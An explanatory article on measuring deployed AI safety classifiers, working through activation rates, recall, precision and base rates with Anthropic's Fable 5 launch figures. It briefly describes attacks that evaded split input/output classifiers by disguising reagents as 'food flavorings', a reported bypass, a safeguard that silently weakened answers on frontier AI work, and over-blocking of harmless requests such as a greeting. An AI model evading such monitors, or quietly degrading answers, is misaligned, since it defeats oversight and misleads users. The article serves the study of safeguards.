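# Evaluating deployed AI safety classifiers beyond how often they trigger

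## What a safety classifier does and the four ways its verdict can turn out

A safety classifier is an automated system that checks whether a request to an AI model, the model's response or a whole conversation falls in a category the provider wants to stop or review. It runs alongside the main model or attaches to it. AI companies use these classifiers mainly where a capable model could help someone do serious damage, such as with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. The classifier gives the provider a second chance to stop them.

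Companies often describe safety classifiers by a single figure. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and said that the model's safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. A session is one continuous use of the model and may contain one request or hundreds. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing what happens when a classifier triggers and how its verdict can be right or wrong.

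### One request from start to finish

Suppose a virologist asks Fable 5 to help her plan an experiment on how a virus enters human cells. Classifiers check the request before the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including memory, files and web search results, so a paper she attached can cause a block even if her question alone would not.

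If the request passes, Fable 5 begins to write, but it may still decline because of its own training. This differs from a classifier block, though a developer's program receives both as a "refusal". *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) points developers to a separate field that names the classifier's category, such as "cyber" or "bio".

Another check covers the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway through. In Anthropic's earlier design, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked only the input and another only the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this split by getting the model to write "food flavorings" where it meant chemical reagents, which looked harmless without the question. An "exchange classifier" replaced the pair. It checks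 the prompt first, then each new part of the answer together with the prompt.

This increased the computing needed to run the safeguards by about 50%, and most of the increase went to harmless conversations. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computing with a two-stage cascade. The first stage scores every exchange, and only those that score above a threshold go on to the second stage, which needs more computing. In the version they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already computes as it reads and writes, so it adds almost no computing. The second stage is a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the Haiku classifier 0.45.

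The first stage can tolerate many false positives because the user may never notice them. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, a flag at this stage escalates the exchange instead of refusing it. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in "shadow" mode, scoring real traffic without acting on it. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. However, the second stage cannot correct the probe's misses, because those exchanges never reach it. If the probe escalates 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, the system can catch at most 95.

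Other companies also run their classifiers in stages. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, launched with a fast classifier that decides only whether content concerns biology, followed by a slower reasoning model that decides what kind of biology it is. The two scan user messages, calls to external tools and the final output, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The cascade in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) has two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model decides those in between. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe on Claude Opus 5 also passes what it flags to a second model.

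What happens after a flag depends on the company and the topic. The simplest action is a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning on Opus 5 get no answer. The virologist would more likely meet a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead of the one she chose. Flagged biology requests to Fable 5 currently go to Opus 5, flagged cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice of the switch. OpenAI sometimes holds a response for an additional check and then releases it. Its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* cautions that the notice of a check does not by itself mean that the company has found a violation.

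Users may not notice other actions at the time. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer. It also investigates patterns of violations and may warn users or close their accounts. OpenAI has biothreat experts review conversations and bans users who seek help with biological weapons.

A wrong flag may therefore briefly delay a user's answer, weaken it or block it entirely. Even when the flag is correct, a dangerous person may still get help from the second-best model.

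### The four outcomes

A session is harmful if the user wants help doing harm, and harmless otherwise. The classifier either flags or passes each session, so there are four possible outcomes. In an invented example, a provider has one million sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A real provider would not know how many of its sessions were harmful.

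| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 90 (harm caught) | 10 (harm missed) | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 5,000 (false alarms) | 994,900 (harmless cases passed) | 999,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

(The exact number of false alarms is 4,999.5.) Four measures come out of the table:

- Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is harmful, whether or not anyone notices: 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%.
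- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 5,000 / 999,900 = 0.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 90 / 5,090 = 1.8%.

It is easy to hear "a false-positive rate of 0.5%" as "one flag in 200 is wrong". In fact about 98 flags in 100 are wrong here, with a classifier that catches nine harmful sessions in ten. Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so half a percent of the large group swamps 90% of the small one. With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the relation is

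precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,000 of them and raise 4,950 false alarms, and its precision would be 65%.

Published figures do not always distinguish the refusal rate on all queries from the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of all queries that the system would refuse, while Anthropic, writing about the same system, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. When harmful queries are this rare, the two rates are nearly equal (0.509% and 0.5% in the example). But a provider can count the first directly, while the second requires knowing which queries were harmless.

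### Moving the threshold

The 90% and the 0.5% are partly the provider's choice. A classifier gives each session a score, and the provider sets the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold keeps every session that was already flagged and may add others, so harm caught and false alarms can only rise or stay level. Raising it has the opposite effect. The scores of harmful and harmless sessions overlap, since a pharmacology student's question about a toxin, for example, can read exactly like a poisoner's. No threshold can therefore catch every harmful session without also flagging some harmless ones.

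Suppose a lower threshold raises recall in the example to 95% and the false-positive rate to 2%. The provider catches five more harmful sessions and raises about 15,000 more false alarms. A higher threshold, with recall at 70% and the false-positive rate at 0.1%, flags about 4,000 fewer harmless sessions but misses 20 more harmful ones. Whether catching five more sessions is worth 15,000 false alarms depends on what those five could lead to, and we can't settle that with statistics. Anthropic chose caution for Fable 5. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose.

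In practice, developers fix either the false-alarm rate or the share of target content the classifier catches, then measure the other. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured how well it withstood attack. OpenAI instead chose a threshold for its biology filter that caught at least 95% of biology-related content. A cascade can use both methods. In an earlier two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attack examples and held the second to the 0.1% limit. A claim that one classifier catches more than another means little unless both were held to the same false-alarm rate.

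### What the classifier is meant to catch

Suppose Fable 5's classifiers flag the virologist's question and Opus 5 answers it. The flag is a correct hit if the classifiers are meant to detect dual-use virology, meaning work that can serve medicine or weapons, but a false alarm if they are meant to detect people who intend harm, because she intends none.

Anthropic defines a classifier's errors by topic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a flag on content that is "out of scope" and a false negative as in-scope content that the classifier missed. The dual-use requests that Anthropic means to block include those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. OpenAI's list of biological threats for ChatGPT agent is also based on topic, and the company acknowledges that its category of high-risk dual-use biology can include research on vaccines and medicines.

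Aiming a classifier at topics makes sense because the text of a request usually shows its topic but often doesn't show its purpose. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. It adds that sophisticated adversaries know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Cybersecurity has the same problem. Anthropic says that for high-risk tasks such as writing exploits, the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A thief and a security tester employed by a bank could send the same prompt. When it trained GPT-5, OpenAI shifted its focus from classifying the user's intent to whether the output is safe.

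Companies can address intent outside the classifier by vetting people. The virologist's employer can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to the company's most capable models for internal research. OpenAI planned a similar trusted access program for ChatGPT agent, under which vetted customers would get detailed answers on dual-use biology but no help with weapons.

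The choice of target changes every measure in the example, even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose all 100 harmful sessions concern the blocked topic, professionals do legitimate work on that topic in another 2,400 sessions, and the classifier flags 2,000 of those 2,400 sessions.

| | Target: harmful intent | Target: blocked topic |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in the target | 100 | 2,500 |
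| Prevalence | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| Correct hits | 90 | 2,090 |
| Misses | 10 | 410 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 1.8% | 41% |

Both columns describe the same 5,090 flags. Recall is lower in the second column because the target now includes 400 professional sessions that the classifier passed. Precision is more than 20 times higher because 2,000 flags on professionals now count as hits instead of errors, although this change doesn't make the professionals any better off.

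A provider can also change what a classifier is meant to flag. At the launch in June 2026, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Fable 5 would fall back for every topic related to biology. By that description, a flag on a patient's question about her lab results was a true positive. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's training rules to let everyday health questions through, and presented the change as a reduction in false positives.

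## How activation rates are counted and reported

The activation rate is the share of sessions, requests or other units in which a safety classifier acts:

activation rate = units in which the classifier acted / all units counted.

In the example of one million sessions, the classifier flagged 5,090, an activation rate of 0.51%. The provider can calculate this rate from its logs without finding out which sessions were harmful. But it first has to decide what unit to use, what counts as the classifier acting, and which products and weeks to include. These decisions can change the rate a hundredfold even if the classifier stays the same.

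### Requests, sessions and users

Suppose the million sessions contain 20 million requests and come from 200,000 users at 5,000 organisations.

| Unit | Total | With at least one flag | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 20,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.04% |
| Session | 1,000,000 | 5,090 | 0.51% |
| User | 200,000 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Organisation | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

All four rows describe the same 8,000 flags. One flag is enough to mark a whole session, user or organisation as affected, and larger units have more chances to be flagged. The rates for users and organisations also depend on the length of the period measured. Someone who opens 20 sessions a week, each with a 4% chance of a flag, has a 56% chance of getting at least one that week if the sessions are independent.

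The step from requests to sessions causes the most confusion, so it is worth working through. Take a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per request and a session of *n* harmless requests. If the requests trigger independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one trigger is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags one request in a thousand would interrupt 0.5% of sessions with five requests, 4.9% of those with 50 and 39% of those with 500.

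An average over all sessions can hide how much more often long sessions trigger the classifier. If 90% of sessions have five requests and 10% have 500, the overall session rate could be 4.4% even though the short sessions almost never trigger it and 39% of the long ones do. Those long sessions contain 92% of all requests.

In practice, triggers are not independent. People stay on a topic, and some work on a flagged topic all day. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes a medical physicist who could not use Fable 5 because he uses the word "nuclear" a lot (The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*). The classifiers also read the earlier conversation, not just the newest message. Anthropic warns users who switch back to Fable 5 after a fallback that another may occur if the original request is still in the conversation.

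For a given request rate, this clustering lowers the session rate. Picture 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each. At 0.1% per request, they contain 50 triggers. If every trigger falls in a different session, 50 sessions are affected, or 5%. If an affected session contains ten triggers on average, only five sessions are affected, or 0.5%. If all 50 triggers fall in one session, the rate is 0.1%. In general,

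session rate = (requests per session × request rate) / average number of triggers in an affected session.

Assuming that requests trigger independently gives a session rate of 4.9% here, close to the top of the possible range. If triggers are concentrated in a few sessions, the actual rate is lower, and the gap grows with session length. Suppose 2% of sessions are about biology, each request in them has a 5% chance of triggering, and nothing else ever triggers. The average is still 0.1% per request. With 500 requests per session, almost every biology session triggers, so the session rate is about 2%, whereas assuming independence gives 39%.

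A session rate can't be converted to a request rate either. If 5% of 50-request sessions trigger the classifier, the share of requests that trigger it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

The product's design also affects the count. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a chat that falls back to Opus stays there until the user starts a new one. Later requests in that chat don't go to Fable 5, so a session that might have produced ten triggers may record only one. By contrast, a developer's program that automatically resends a blocked request can add a trigger with every attempt.

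### Which actions and products count

A classifier can act without the user noticing, and a provider may or may not count such actions in the activation rate it reports. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%, and either figure could be reported as an activation rate.

Counts of how often Fable 5's safeguards activate can be ambiguous in the same way. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those the model should allow, monitor or block. Monitoring doesn't interrupt the user, so a count of fallbacks omits it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another layer, in which Claude judges the conversation it has just had and gives it a priority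 score for human review. A count of fallbacks omits these flags too, because the user already has the answer by then.

At launch, when Fable 5 detected work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, one safeguard deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Within days, after researchers protested, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead, in a statement that the developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A count of fallbacks would have missed these requests under the original design but should include them under the new one.

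The 0.03% is also hard to compare with the 5%, because "traffic" doesn't specify what was counted. If it means sessions, the safeguard would affect about one session in 3,300. If it means requests, the safeguard would affect about 1.5% of sessions, assuming each session has 50 requests and each request has an independent 0.03% chance of triggering it.

Ordinary refusals by the main model are separate from classifier activations, since no classifier acts in them. Anthropic's (2026) system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, covers the model's refusals of harmless prompts separately and describes their rates as very low. Outside testers often combine refusals and classifier activations because both leave them without an answer. According to The Decoder, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back or refused on roughly 8% to 9% of the firm's tasks,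 mostly scientific ones.

That share is consistent with Anthropic's "less than 5%" because Artificial Analysis counted tasks instead of sessions, included refusals, and used test questions that are harder and more scientific than what most people ask. The share was even higher on other tests. A chart in the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a 100% fallback rate for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark.

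The same trigger has different results in different products. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request automatically falls back to an Opus model. In the Messages API, which developers' programs use to access the model, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a reason, and fallback happens only if the developer has set it up. A provider that counts fallbacks therefore has to decide how to treat blocked API requests and how to define a "session" when a program sends its requests one at a time.

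### Anthropic's launch figure, word by word

In its Fable 5 launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards trigger, "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". Later in the post, it wrote that its early data showed "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". The two percentages add up to 100, so they probably come from one measurement, but the first statement refers to safeguards triggering and the second to fallbacks.

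"Less than 5%" is an upper limit. A true rate of 4.9% would satisfy it, and so would the 0.51% in the invented example, although a rate of 4.9% would interrupt almost ten times as many sessions. Shortening the figure to "5%" turns the limit into an estimate, and one that "less than 5%" excludes.

The phrase "on average" doesn't specify what Anthropic averaged over. It could have divided the number of sessions that triggered the classifier by the total number of sessions, or calculated a rate for each day or product and averaged those rates. The results can differ when some products have many more sessions than others. Suppose a chat app has 900,000 sessions with a rate of 2%, and a coding tool has 100,000 sessions with a rate of 10%. The pooled rate is 2.8%, while the average of the two products' rates is 6%. Neither method gives the risk that a particular biologist or security engineer faces.

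The reported rate depends most on the choice to count by session. The same data would give a lower percentage per request and a higher one per user. Anthropic did not define a session in the post. If closing and reopening a chat starts a new session, for example, the number of sessions rises and the rate falls.

The "early data" can include at most a few hours of public use, because Anthropic published the statement on the day of the launch. The rest must have come from before the release, perhaps from customers with early access. The post names several companies that tested the model, including the payment processor Stripe and the trading firm IMC. If companies like these supplied much of the data, it would have contained fewer questions about viruses and medicines than the public soon asked.

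The classifiers also kept changing. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch and got a normal answer soon after.

Read literally, "no fallback at all" includes sessions in which the API blocked a request and nothing replaced the answer, and sessions in which Fable 5 quietly weakened its answer on frontier AI development. Anthropic may have counted API blocks as fallbacks, which would be sensible, but the wording doesn't make this clear. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only the classifiers introduced with Fable 5. The Anthropic system card distinguishes these from an older set that blocks requests about chemical and biological weapons and also runs on the company's other recent frontier models.

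Anthropic's launch post does not give the number of sessions, their typical length, the dates, or the split between apps and API, which a reader would need to work out how many people the safeguards interrupted. It also omits the rate for each classifier and the share of triggers that were false, which a reader would need to judge whether the interruptions were justified. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests", but this is consistent with any share of false triggers above zero.

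### Changes after the launch

The launch figure describes a system that Anthropic soon replaced. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and when it brought the model back on 1 July, it added a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic said this classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no new session rate. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, users complained that the relaunched model frequently fell back to Opus 4.8 and that the filters blocked many software development tasks.

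On 7 August Anthropic announced an update to its biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The effect on the overall rate depends on how much of that rate biology accounted for. Suppose 4% of sessions triggered a classifier before the update, each for only one reason. An 85% cut would lower the rate to 2.3% if biology accounted for half of those sessions, but only to about 3.7% if it accounted for a tenth. The 85% also refers to fallbacks, and the number of affected sessions may not fall by the same proportion. A session with ten fallbacks still counts as affected if an update removes nine of them.

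Anthropic again described the change by comparison for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Its system card says that the updated safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Logan Kelly, on the software vendor Waxell's blog, puts the reduction for the cybersecurity safeguards at 60%. As with the 85%, readers would need the starting level to convert this figure into a rate.

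### Two misreadings

Anthropic's launch figure includes all triggers, correct and incorrect, on every covered topic, but many readers took it for a false-positive rate. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* makes this mistake in its title, though Anthropic admitted no such thing, and goes on to warn that even a low false-positive rate can affect millions of users.

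The greeting comes instead from a customer's bug report about a session in which the safeguard fired although the only user input was "hello!". The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* includes this complaint and correctly quotes Anthropic's statement. The Executive Brief merged the two into a claim about how often the model blocks a greeting. One bug report shows that such a block can happen, but not how often.

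How much the misreading matters depends on what the classifier is meant to catch. The activation rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal when the target is harmful intent, as in the example, but they can differ widely when the target is a topic. Suppose 3% of sessions concern a blocked topic, and the classifier flags all of these and 1% of the rest. Its activation rate is about 4%, but its false-positive rate is 1%. Anthropic defines false positives by topic, and by that definition the false-positive rate was below the activation rate, though the company did not say by how much.

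Another misreading makes the safeguards look far less intrusive than they were. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* attributes a rate of about 0.05% of queries to Anthropic, but that figure does not appear in the launch post. It matches the share of traffic flagged by the system Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, before Anthropic extended its classifiers to cover more topics for Fable 5. It is unclear whether the article took its number from there.

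The same system can have a low activation rate per request and a much higher one per session. If a classifier triggered on 0.05% of requests, and the triggers were independent, it would affect 4.9% of sessions with 100 requests each. A reader who mistook 0.05% for the chance of an interrupted session would underestimate that chance by a factor of almost 100. When two companies publish different rates, the lower one may reflect a more precise classifier, but it may equally reflect a smaller unit of counting, a narrower list of blocked topics or customers who rarely ask about biology.

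### What the rate measures well

The activation rate measures interruptions well. A user whose work stops or moves to a weaker model is affected whether or not the flag was correct, so the provider can count interruptions without judging the flags. When a product keeps a chat on the fallback model after a trigger, the session is the right unit to count, because one trigger affects the rest of the chat. But the session rate treats early and late triggers alike. A trigger on the fifth of 50 requests sends 46 requests to Opus, while a trigger on the last sends one. A provider could also report the share of requests that the fallback model answered.

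The rate also helps people plan for compute and engineering work. In a cascade, an escalation rate of 5.5% means running the more compute-intensive second stage 55,000 times per million exchanges. A developer who knows how often the API blocks requests like hers can decide whether a fallback is worth setting up.

How much safeguards worsen a model's answers must be measured separately from how often they trigger. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, with its normal safeguards running. Mythos 5.1, the same model with the safeguards for vetted users, scored 60.9%, according to Kelly.

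Staff who review flagged conversations need to know the rate of flags sent for review, which users never see. Zhang and colleagues report a 1% false-positive rate for the self-assessment layer on Fable 5, measured against a stronger classifier's labels. At that rate, a million mostly harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false flags, and reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. A priority score helps because reviewers can start with the conversations that look most serious and stop when they run out of time.

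Finally, a provider that counts the same way every day can use the rate to notice when something has changed. Suppose the invented provider has a million sessions a day and normally flags 5,090 of them. If flags were independent, the daily count would typically vary by about 70 (the square root of 5,090) by chance, so a day with 5,500 flags would stand out. Clustering makes the count vary more, so the provider should compare each day's count with the variation it has seen before.

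A jump in the number of flags could come from a new version of the classifier, an app update that adds a suspicious word to every prompt, a biology exam at a large university or a wave of attacks. Splitting the count by classifier, product and customer quickly narrows down the cause. If all the extra flags come from one coding tool on the day of its update, engineers can start by checking that update.

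## Why the activation rate does not show whether harm is caught

Every session in which a classifier acts is either harmful or harmless. The activation rate is therefore the sum of two parts: the harm the classifier caught and its false alarms, each as a share of all sessions. With *p* for prevalence, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

activation rate = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

In the example of one million sessions, caught harmful sessions add 0.01% × 90% = 0.009% to the activation rate, and false alarms add 99.99% × 0.5% ≈ 0.5%. The total is about 0.51%, and less than a fiftieth of it comes from harmful sessions.

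This equation shows why the activation rate does not measure safety when serious harm is rare. If *p* is tiny, then *pr* is tiny whatever the recall, and 1 − *p* is almost one. The activation rate is therefore nearly equal to the false-positive rate, and recall barely affects it.

The equation holds for any classifier that either flags or passes each session, as long as every term refers to the same sessions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies it at Pinterest, where a language model labels sampled posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. Suppose 0.1% of views are of such content, and the model flags 90% of those views and 0.1% of all others. The measured share is then 0.19%, almost twice the true share. When violations are this rare, false positives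 distort the estimate far more than missed violations do.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson described it for systems that detect network intrusions. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still wrongly flagged about one in 100 harmless events, with rare exceptions that wrongly flagged one in 1,000.

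### Comparing recall of 99% with recall of 10%

Suppose the provider in the example can choose between two classifiers that both flag 0.5% of harmless sessions. One catches 99 of the 100 harmful sessions, and the other catches 10. The first produces about 5,099 flags and the second about 5,010, so their activation rates are 0.510% and 0.501%.

The gap of 89 flags is slightly larger than the chance variation in the count, which is about 71 if flags are independent. If each classifier ran on its own million sessions, the one that misses 90 harmful sessions would produce more flags than the other about one time in five.

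More data would reduce the role of chance. Over 100 million sessions, the gap grows to 8,900 flags, while the chance variation grows only to about 710. But the provider would still need an extremely precise figure for the false-positive rate. A classifier with 10% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5089% produces as many flags as one with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. To work out recall from the activation rate, the provider has to subtract the false positives, and an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the recall estimate by 100 percentage points.

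A classifier that ignores the content and flags 5% of sessions at random would catch about five of the 100 harmful sessions. Its activation rate would be the same as that of a classifier that catches all 100 and also flags 49,900 harmless sessions. The equation for the activation rate can be rewritten as *f* + *p*(*r* − *f*). For the random classifier, *r* and *f* are equal, so the second term is zero and the rate would stay at 5% even if every session were harmful. The standard method for estimating prevalence from an imperfect classifier, described in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), fails in this case because it would have to divide by zero.

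*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, comparing the check's verdicts with those of people who read the full conversations. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In an earlier set of 381, it flagged 121 (32%), but only because the agent had not responded at all in those conversations. A language model also scored the agent's answers and often detected the defects, but its scores were not connected to the check, so neither rate measured how many bad answers the agent gave. The defects were mostly mishandled orders, but a similar missing connection in a safety classifier could also go unnoticed.

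### What the rate does limit

Although the activation rate can't measure recall, it does limit what recall and precision can be. A classifier can't catch more harmful sessions than it flags, so *pr* is at most the activation rate, and

recall ≤ activation rate / prevalence.

Precision is *pr* divided by the activation rate, and recall is at most 100%, so

precision ≤ prevalence / activation rate.

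The limit on recall is informative only when the activation rate is lower than the prevalence. Suppose investigators know from other evidence that at least 1,000 of a million sessions were harmful, and the classifier flagged 200. Its recall is at most 20%, even if every flag was correct. In the running example, the limit is about 5,100%, which is uninformative because recall cannot exceed 100% anyway.

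The limit on precision is informative in the opposite case, when the activation rate is higher than the prevalence. In the running example, the limit is 0.01% / 0.509%, or about 2%, close to the true precision of 1.8%. Someone who knew the prevalence could conclude that about 98% of the flags were false alarms without reading any of them. A rough ceiling on prevalence also helps. If at most 1,000 of the million sessions were harmful, precision is at most 20%.

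Neither limit gives the provider what it would most like to have, which is a minimum for recall. Take any activation rate *a* between *p* and 1 − *p*, and choose any recall from 0% to 100%. Setting

*f* = (*a* − *pr*) / (1 − *p*)

always gives a false-positive rate between 0% and 100%, so a classifier with that recall and that activation rate is possible. In the example, every activation rate from 0.01% to 99.99% is consistent with every level of recall. The provider would have to flag more than 99.99% of sessions before the rate alone guaranteed that it had caught anything.

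Anthropic's launch figure of "less than 5%" is even less informative because it is only an upper limit. Calculating a limit on precision requires a minimum activation rate, which the figure doesn't provide. The figure would give a useful upper limit on recall only if more than 5% of Fable 5's sessions were harmful.

### When harm is common or concentrated

Where harm is common, the activation rate can reveal that a classifier misses most of it. If half of all emails are spam, a filter with a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags about 50% of emails at 99% recall and about 5% at 10% recall. Anyone who knew roughly how much spam to expect would notice the difference.

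*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to look for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give AI agents new abilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills, and after correcting for its errors, the researchers estimated that 26.5% were vulnerable. The two figures are close because the errors nearly cancelled out. The classifier wrongly flagged about 4.3% of all skills and missed vulnerabilities in about 4.6%. If it had caught only 10% of the vulnerable skills instead of 82.5%, it would have flagged only about 7% of all skills. The researchers knew that the flag rate was close to the truth only because they had also checked 200 skills with known labels.

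Between these extremes, recall affects the activation rate more when harmful messages are more common. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages on online platforms. For social engineering, in which a scammer manipulates someone into giving away money or access, the service caught 92.5% of harmful English test cases and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. With those error rates, it would flag 5.2% of messages if 1% were harmful, and halving its recall would lower the activation rate only to 4.7%. If 10% of messages were harmful, halving recall would lower the activation rate from 13.1% to 8.5%. The false-positive rate on ordinary messages is probably below 4.3%, since Tuzhykov made most of the harmless test cases resemble harmful ones.

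Harm can also be rare overall but common in one account. One of Fable 5's classifiers targets distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model, and Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts. Suppose one customer runs 2,000 of the million sessions, and 1,800 of these are harmful. At 90% recall, the classifier flags about 1,620 of them. This raises the total number of flags by almost a third and gives the customer an activation rate of 81%, which would stand out in any breakdown by customer. But if the classifier catches only 0.5% of the harmful sessions, the customer's rate is the same as everyone else's, so a normal rate doesn't show that an account is harmless.

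The premise that harmful requests are rare is much safer for biological weapons, because very few people are likely to seek help with one. Defining the target as a whole topic makes it more common, but the activation rate still shows little about whether the classifier catches dangerous queries. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, the activation rate depended partly on how well the classifier recognised biology. But most of those queries would have been ordinary questions, so missing the few dangerous ones would hardly have changed the rate.

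### Whether a higher rate means more safety

Anthropic's argument for its safety margin seems to imply that a higher activation rate means more safety. The company set Fable 5's classifiers to pass only requests that look, in its words, "very clearly safe." In a later description of its cybersecurity categories, Anthropic says the margin includes many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some benign ones, such as debugging. Widening the margin blocks more harmless requests and lets fewer harmful ones through.

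This argument holds when a provider lowers the threshold of one classifier and changes nothing else, because recall then can't fall, though it may not rise by much. A lower threshold catches a dangerous request that looks slightly suspicious, but not one disguised so well that the classifier scores it as clearly safe. In the first section's example, lowering the threshold added about 15,000 false alarms and caught five more harmful sessions. If all the attackers missed at the original threshold had disguised their requests that well, it would have caught no more harmful sessions.

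The margin also provides a buffer, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only the probably harmless requests in the margin. Anthropic says this is what happened in the bypass that led it to retrain the cybersecurity classifier in June 2026.

The argument fails when we compare different classifiers. Suppose classifier A evaluates the whole exchange, while classifier B reacts mainly to suspicious words. Both process the same million sessions, of which 100 are harmful.

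| Classifier and threshold | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, high threshold | 70 | 1,000 | 0.11% |
| A, medium threshold | 90 | 5,000 | 0.51% |
| A, low threshold | 95 | 19,998 | 2.01% |
| B, high threshold | 40 | 5,000 | 0.50% |
| B, low threshold | 60 | 19,998 | 2.01% |

Either classifier catches more harm at a lower threshold. But B at its low threshold activates four times as often as A at its medium threshold, and B misses 40 harmful sessions while A misses 10. At their low thresholds, A and B activate equally often, yet A catches 95 harmful sessions and B catches 60.

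Retraining creates the same difficulty, because a retrained classifier may score the same sessions differently. The evidence that Anthropic's June retraining stopped the reported bypass came from testing the bypass itself. The retrained classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, but that increase would not have shown that the bypass had stopped working.

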